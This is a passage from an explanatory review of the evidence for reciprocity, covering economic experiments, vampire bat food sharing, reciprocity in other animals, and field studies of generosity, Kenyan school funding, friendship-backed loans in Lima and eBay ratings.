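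Camera and Casari (2009) found more cooperation with smaller groups and a larger benefit, equivalent to b = 4 and c = 1 with δ = 0.95. Groups of four cooperated at a high and stable rate, while groups of 14 were closer to the single-round level. Contagion may explain little of the cooperation even in groups of four, because many people cooperate in a single round when payoffs are this favourable, and about a third of players in this experiment cooperated unconditionally. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation among anonymous strangers is unlikely unless the group is small and the payoffs favour it.

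Information about partners can increase cooperation, as the models of reputation predict. Schwartz and colleagues (2000) found that people who could see their partner's past behavior cooperated significantly more, because they rewarded partners who had cooperated. But the kind of information matters. In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, showing people their partner's last move made no significant difference, while showing them the average payoff from the partner's previous match did.

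Wedekind and Milinski (2000) tested indirect reciprocity on its own. Students had repeated chances to give money to others and knew that no recipient would later have the chance to repay them. Before each decision, they saw how often the recipient had given to others. They gave more often to people who had been generous.

Refusing to help an ungenerous person brings blame under image scoring but not under standing, and experiments have produced conflicting evidence about which rule people use. Milinski and colleagues (2001) placed in each group a player who never gave, and the pattern of giving fitted image scoring better. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) found that donors gave more when they could also see how the recipient's earlier partner had behaved, which they needed to know to recognise a justified refusal. People may want to judge the reasons for an act but struggle to keep track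 of them when the history is complicated.

Yoeli and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of reputation outside the laboratory. Working with an electricity company, they invited 2,413 people to join a programme to prevent blackouts, which benefits everyone whether or not they take part. Some had to sign up by name where their neighbours could see, while others used an anonymous code. Visibility tripled participation, an effect more than four times that of a $25 payment the company had offered before. The experiment measured sign-ups, so it shows that people help more when others are watching, but not that those who signed up later gained anything from their neighbours.

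### Estimating the mix of motives

Other experiments use several one-shot games to estimate how much weight people give to different motives. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) used a model that combined self-interest, regard for the other person's payoff and the Kantian concern of Homo moralis, meaning concern for what would happen if the other person acted the same way. This model explained behaviour better than models with only regard for others or only Kantian concern.

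In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) studied the ultimatum game, in which a responder can refuse a proposer's split of a sum of money and leave both with nothing. People in the responder's role often refuse low offers.

In the model, people give weight κ to this Kantian concern and 1 − κ to their own payoff. They also lose α for each unit by which they fall behind the other person, and may dislike being ahead. The paper calls α spite, because someone who is behind would then pay to reduce the other's payoff. Suppose the sum is 10 and the offer is x. Accepting brings the responder a direct benefit of (1 − κ)x but leaves them 10 − 2x behind the proposer. As long as they would themselves offer at least x, their Kantian concern gives them no further reason to accept or refuse. They refuse if

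(1 − κ)x < α(10 − 2x).

Kantian concern (κ) makes responders refuse more offers, but only if they also dislike being behind (α). With α = 0, nobody refuses a positive offer, however high their κ. With α = 1/4, a responder refuses anything below 1.67 if κ = 0, and anything below 2.5 if κ = 1/2. The limit is higher in the second case because the responder gives less weight to the money they would lose by refusing.

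Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimated three types of people and used them to predict behaviour in the ultimatum game. They predicted that two of the types would refuse low offers. One of these gives nothing in the dictator game and the other gives a substantial share, but both have similar levels of Kantian concern, which could explain why both generous and ungenerous people refuse low offers. But the predicted refusal thresholds are well below those found in earlier experiments, so the estimates support the pattern of refusals better than the exact amounts.

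Refusing an offer in a single anonymous game costs the responder money, just as resisting an extortioner cost the students money in a longer game. Refusers could spread in the small populations of the earlier bargaining model, but the experiments measure the motive to refuse in people today and can't show whether it evolved that way.

### What people bring to the laboratory

Earnings in these experiments are a poor substitute for reproductive success. A round in the extortion experiment was worth at most €0.50, and participants kept their winnings whether or not anyone copied them. The experiments can show which behaviour earns more money with a given set of partners, and whether people move towards it, but not whether it leads to more descendants.

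Sessions are also short. The games in the pooled data averaged 3.1 rounds, and the extortion experiment took about an hour. Even the 500-round games between students and programs are brief compared with the time fair-minded learners needed in the simulations.

People also bring habits from longer relationships into experiments. In the first game, about half cooperate even when the chance of another round is only one in ten. Those who cooperate in their first round are 29 percentage points more likely to cooperate in later games, controlling for payoffs, δ and recent experience. Dreber and colleagues point out that people evolved in small groups where they met repeatedly and there was always a chance that others would find out what they had done. Participants may still act as if their reputation were at stake even when an experimenter promises anonymity and a single meeting.

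Most participants are students, who may not be typical. In an experiment similar to Camera and Casari's, Bigoni and colleagues (2013) found that university staff cooperated less than students had, though still more than one would expect in single-round games. Rossetti and Hilbe caution against extending laboratory results to other species or to everyday life, where reciprocity is harder to measure because people aren't told the benefit, the cost or the chance of meeting again.

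## What observation of animals and human societies shows

When field researchers see two animals help each other, they usually can't tell whether either would stop if the other did. To show convincingly that reciprocity occurs in nature, researchers need evidence that individuals return help, and that they do so because of what a partner did before, not just because the partner is a relative or is nearby. To explain why helping persists, researchers also need to show that helpers get more food, money or offspring than those who help less.

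Balanced exchange alone is weak evidence of reciprocity. If each bat in a roost feeds whichever hungry bat is next to it, two bats that often roost side by side will give each other similar amounts of food over a year, even if neither remembers any donation.

### Vampire bats

Common vampire bats feed only on blood. *Reciprocal Altruism Between Male Vampire Bats, Desmodus Rotundus* (Denault and McFarlane, 1995) reports that about 8% of adults fail to find any on a given night, and that a bat can starve after 48 to 72 hours without food. If failures were independent from night to night, an adult would go hungry two nights in a row about twice a year. A bat that has fed can regurgitate some of the blood for a hungry roost-mate.

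Food sharing among vampire bats became a textbook example of reciprocity after Wilkinson (1984), in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, concluded that sharing in the wild depended equally and independently on relatedness and on the opportunity to reciprocate. But Wilkinson measured opportunity by how often two bats roosted together, not by which of them had fed the other.

Most of the food donations seen among wild vampire bats were within families. In *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*, Carter and Wilkinson (2013) report that 70% of the 110 donations Wilkinson saw in Costa Rica were from mothers to their pups. In 21 of the other cases, Wilkinson knew both the kinship and the roosting habits of the bats, and 16 of those donations were between close relatives and only one was between non-relatives.

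The evidence that unrelated bats return help came from nine captive bats, taken from two populations. Each night, Wilkinson withheld food from one bat, then returned that bat to the others, which had fed. In 12 of 13 cases of sharing, donor and recipient came from the same population. On six occasions, a hungry bat could have received food from an unrelated bat it had fed earlier. This happened four times, more often than chance would predict.

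*Cooperation and Social Bonds in Common Vampire Bats* (Carter, 2015) describes a larger experiment that Carter and Wilkinson ran in a captive colony whose members had lived together for years. Over about two years, they fasted 20 bats one at a time and recorded 204 donations. A hungry bat received food from about four donors on average and typically regained a fifth of the weight it had lost within two hours of being fed.

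The best predictor of how much food one bat gave another was how much it had received from that bat. On its own, food received accounted for 27% of the variation in donations, compared with 14% for grooming received and 4% for relatedness. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were nearly unrelated, close to the 67% expected if bats ignored kinship.

The bats clearly had mutual relationships, but their exchanges were much less regular from one occasion to the next. What a bat gave was only weakly correlated (0.28) with what its partner had last given it, and even this correlation appeared only after the researchers allowed for how much the hungry bat received from all donors.

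### Other reasons to feed a roost-mate

Donors started 62% of the feeding bouts that did not involve mothers feeding their young, which suggests that bats do not share food simply because hungry ones pester them. Older and larger bats, which might be better at pestering, also received no more food than others.

Bats might also feed non-relatives because they mistake them for kin. Hammerstein suggested this explanation for Wilkinson's captive experiment, in which almost no relatives were present. In the later colony, which contained many relatives, bats still fed non-relatives. This is evidence against the suggestion but doesn't rule it out, because years in one cage may have disrupted the bats' usual ways of telling relatives from other companions.

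A third possibility is that bats feed everyone in the roost because some are likely to be relatives. In a model by Foster, such indiscriminate help can persist when average relatedness is as low as 0.05, and Wilkinson's estimates for wild groups ranged from 0.02 to 0.11. But the model assumes that no bat cheats, reciprocates or favours its own relatives. The captive bats also had particular partners and largely kept them over six months.

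Pseudoreciprocity, in which helping is worthwhile because the recipient's self-interested behaviour happens to benefit the helper, is harder to exclude. A roost-mate that survives may keep the helper's pups warm or lead the helper to prey, so feeding it could be worthwhile even if it never gave blood in return. Some roost-mates may be more useful than others, so a lasting preference for certain partners fits this explanation as well as it fits reciprocity.

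### When a partner stops giving

The direct test of reciprocity is to stop one bat from feeding another and see whether the second bat responds. Carter and Wilkinson (2015), in *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*, did this with 14 adult females, fasting each one six times. In three of those fasts, they prevented a regular donor from helping by removing it or fasting it too. A strict reciprocator would then give less to the partner that had failed to help, and perhaps more to others.

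The females received less food while the donor was unavailable, so other bats did not fully make up for the loss. Their relationships with the missing donors still appeared unaffected afterwards. Carter concludes that close relatives, at least, were clearly not enforcing cooperation through strict tit-for-tat.

This does not rule out a slower kind of reciprocity. A bat might judge a partner by the share of past occasions on which it helped. If the partner helped 20 times out of 20 and then missed three, its record would fall only from 100% to 87%, and the resulting change in the bat's behaviour would be hard to detect. The experiment lasted three weeks, and Carter says in a blog post of the same title (2015) that it was cut short and should have run longer. Bats may also make some allowance for a partner that is absent or hungry rather than unwilling to help, much as people in the noisy laboratory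 games mostly overlooked accidental defections.

Bats also take a long time to start sharing food. Carter and Wilkinson put five females from distant sites together. None begged for food at six days, but some did at three weeks and again at five. They groomed one another more and more, but none shared food. In this group and three others caught in the wild, 48 fasting trials produced no sharing. *Long-term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted by their initial interactions* (2024) compares the first six hours of contact between 35 pairs of strangers with their later grooming and food sharing, and suggests that first impressions matter little.

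### What helping earns a bat

In *Social bet-hedging in vampire bats*, Carter, Farine and Wilkinson (2017) used the same experiment to test whether generous bats received more food. They counted how many unrelated females each bat had fed over the previous four years, and measured the food it received by how long it licked donors' mouths.

When a bat's key donor was available, having fed more non-relatives brought no advantage. The bat received about 52 seconds less feeding for each additional unrelated female it had fed, but this difference could easily be due to chance. When the key donor was missing, it received about 56 seconds more for each one. For comparison, a typical donation in the earlier colony experiment lasted 191 seconds. The researchers call this social bet-hedging. A bat that helps many others may gain less in ordinary times, but it has other partners to turn to when its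 best one is away.

This experiment comes closer than the other bat studies to showing that helpers gain more, but nobody assigned bats to be generous, so some other trait, such as sociability, could lead a bat both to feed more companions and to receive more food. The experiment also measured food received, whereas selection acts on survival and offspring. Extra food in an emergency must matter a good deal to an animal that can starve in three days, but the experiment did not measure its effect on either.

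Counting only the blood that vampire bats share could also understate the value of a good partner. Ripperger and Carter (2021), in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, found that the bats' long-term relationships predicted which of them met while foraging. Silk and colleagues linked close bonds between female baboons to longer lives and better survival of offspring. Those results concern the value of strong relationships, which isn't quite the same as the value of giving help.

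### How common reciprocity is outside humans

Biologists differ widely on how common reciprocity is among animals. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* (2023) cites evidence of reciprocal exchange in over 160 species. *Game theory in biology* (2023) calls the issue unsettled but reports a growing tendency to look for explanations other than reciprocity, and cites a review that found firm evidence of it to be rare.

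Carter argues that much of the disagreement is about how to define reciprocity. Some researchers count any investment in a partner as reciprocity if the investor gives less when the partner returns less. This definition includes even plants and the fungi on their roots, which exchange nutrients and supply more to partners that supply more in return. Others require an animal to plan ahead and resist an immediate temptation, or look only for strict turn-taking. Blue jays, for example, failed to learn tit-for-tat in a laboratory prisoner's dilemma that had none of the cues they would meet in nature.

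A more substantive disagreement is about payoffs. Pied flycatchers join their neighbours in mobbing predators, and field experiments suggest that they reciprocate. But the birds that start a mob often have a nest close by, and those that join later run less risk and benefit if the predator leaves. Birds of other species often join too. If the benefit of joining outweighs the risk, a bird has no temptation to stay away, and reciprocity isn't needed to explain why it joins.

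The same behaviour can be a prisoner's dilemma for one animal but not for another. A male lion whose group loses its territory to intruders may lose all his offspring, so he may do better by confronting the intruders alone than by hanging back with everyone else. If so, he is not in a prisoner's dilemma. A lioness stands to lose only some of her offspring, so she may be in one. To settle such cases, researchers would need to know what each animal would have gained by not helping, which they can rarely measure.

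Laboratory experiments provide better evidence that animals respond to past help. Norway rats return help in a food-giving task that researchers have replicated many times, according to Enghelhardt, Paulsson and Taborsky (2023), in *Assessment of help value affects reciprocation in Norway rats*. Capuchin monkeys have consistently reciprocated food sharing in repeated experiments, as *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys?* (2025) notes. But Carter and Wilkinson point out that in most controlled experiments, animals either give up very little by helping or have to be trained to help. Vampire bats help each other naturally and give up more to do so, but the evidence that their helping depends on past help is weaker.

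### Generous people's food, income and children

People in small-scale societies exchange food constantly, and researchers can observe who helps whom in a crisis. Gurven and colleagues (2000) studied the Ache of Paraguay, who live by foraging and farming. People who had produced and shared more food than average received more food, from more people, when they were sick or injured. This resembles the way food sharing insures vampire bats against a night without food. But the generous Ache were also productive, so their neighbours may have helped them as much to keep good hunters healthy as to reward their generosity.

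*Generosity pays* (Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues, 2018) compared the incomes and numbers of children of selfish and unselfish people in large societies. It used four large data sets, two of which followed the same people over time. Unselfish people tended to have more children and higher incomes. A separate survey found that most people expect selfish people to earn more.

Pacific Standard's *Altruists Make More Money and Have More Kids* describes research that measured generosity in Britain in 2010 by how much people gave to charity and how much time they spent volunteering. By 2016, generous people had seen larger increases in income and number of children. In an American data set covering 14 years, the most generous quarter had the highest incomes and the most children.

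In the other two data sets, one American and one European, moderately unselfish people tended to have the highest incomes. The researchers speculate that the most unselfish people may earn less because they accept low pay for work that helps others.

These studies compare types of people living in the same society, which is the comparison that matters for selection. But the direction of cause is uncertain. People with more money can give more away, and parents may volunteer because their children's school asks them to. Measuring generosity first and changes in income later reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A student who expects a well-paid career can afford to be generous before their pay rises, and a parent who volunteers at a first child's school may already be planning a second child.

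Family background could also affect both generosity and income. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues measured children's altruism in experiments with real rewards, and asked about their trust and everyday behaviour. According to Lewis's summary of the results in *The next generation* (2019), children's concern for others was systematically related to their families' socioeconomic status. Giving randomly chosen children a mentor for a year made them more prosocial, and the difference remained two years later. If growing up in a well-off family makes people more generous and also helps them earn more, generous adults will have higher incomes even if generosity itself earns them nothing.

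The data also don't show how generosity would lead to higher income or more children. Charities' beneficiaries rarely repay donors, so any benefit would have to come from others, perhaps friends, employers or partners who value generous people. Kimmo Eriksson, one of the researchers, considers stronger social relationships a plausible explanation but told PsyPost, in *Study finds selfish people have fewer children and earn less money*, that their data could not test it. A simpler possible explanation for the fertility result, which the researchers also raise, is that selfish people are less interested in having children because of the sacrifices involved.

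If unselfish people have more children, unselfishness will spread genetically only to the extent that children inherit it. The researchers think that genes promoting selfishness may be becoming less common, but they expect norms and institutions to have more influence than genes on how selfishly people behave.

### Schools and wells in western Kenya

Paying for a village school or well is a real-life version of the group game. Miguel and Gugerty (2005), whose work Wolitzky describes, found that ethnically diverse areas of rural western Kenya had less funding for primary schools, worse school facilities and worse-maintained wells.

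Miguel and Gugerty also read the minutes of school committee meetings. In more ethnically diverse areas, committees were less likely to urge parents who were behind on school fees to pay promptly, or to recommend that the village chief visit them. They conclude that people can put pressure on members of their own ethnic group, whom they know and depend on, but not on members of other groups.

The community enforces payment through social pressure on named individuals, backed by the chief's authority, rather than by closing the school when one parent has not paid. This fits the theorems, in which punishing individuals works far better in large groups than withdrawing cooperation from everyone.

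An alternative explanation is that people care more about members of their own group and so contribute more willingly when they live among them. Laboratory experiments in Kampala, Uganda, by Habyarimana and colleagues (2007) provide evidence against this. People were as generous to other ethnic groups as to their own unless recipients could see who was giving, in which case they favoured their own. The Kenyan records alone cannot separate the two explanations, and neither can Miguel and Gugerty's formal model, which assumes that sanctions work only within groups. The records also don't show whether villagers who contributed ended up better off than those who did not.

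### Borrowing from friends in Lima

Karlan and colleagues (2009) studied loans between friends in two shantytowns in Lima, Peru, each with several hundred residents. In their model, friendships act as collateral because a borrower who does not repay loses the friendship of the lender and of anyone who vouched for the loan.

Suppose Rosa wants to borrow from Luis, and their friendship is worth 20 to them. Rosa is also friends with Carmen, a friendship worth 50, and Carmen's friendship with Luis is worth 30. Carmen can vouch for up to 30, because for a larger sum she would be willing to sacrifice her friendship with Luis. Together with the direct friendship, this allows Rosa to borrow up to 50. If Rosa and Carmen became closer, the limit would not change, because a chain of friends supports only as much credit as its least valuable friendship is worth. If Carmen and Luis's friendship were worth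 40, the limit would rise to 60.

To test this, Karlan and colleagues asked residents to name up to ten people they spent the most time with, and the friends they had borrowed from in the past year. They used time spent together as a measure of a friendship's value. As the model predicts, direct and indirect connections mattered about equally for borrowing, and the importance of a chain of friends depended largely on its weakest link.

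The weakest-link pattern is hard to explain just by sociable people borrowing more. But time together is an imperfect measure of a friendship's value. People may spend time with those they already trust, or see more of each other because of a loan. The model also assumes that default permanently ends friendships, but the survey recorded who borrowed from whom, not what happened to people who failed to repay.

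### Ratings on eBay

Online marketplaces such as eBay rely on public records of past trades. Courts step in only in the worst cases, so a buyer who receives shoddy goods can do little more than leave a bad rating. Wolitzky cites a large literature documenting that such systems work in practice.

At first, buyers and sellers rated each other, which let sellers discourage complaints. A cheated buyer who left a bad rating could expect one in return. Staying silent protected the buyer's own record but left the next buyer without a warning.

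Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) found strong signs of such retaliation in transactions from 2006 and 2007. Sellers were especially likely to rate buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, most of all when both ratings were negative. The two parties' ratings were also highly correlated, though this could be because both sides are usually pleased when a sale goes well and annoyed when it goes badly. In 2008 eBay switched to a system in which only sellers receive ratings, probably because of concerns about retaliation.

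Tit-for-tat between two traders was thus undermining the indirect reciprocity that the whole market depended on. The change protected honest complaints, but it also stopped sellers from using ratings to warn one another about bad buyers.

Even when ratings are honest, a well-rated seller's success is hard to interpret. The prospect of a bad rating may make sellers behave better, or ratings may help buyers find sellers who would have been honest anyway. Well-rated sellers may also describe their goods more clearly or ship them sooner, and win customers for those reasons.
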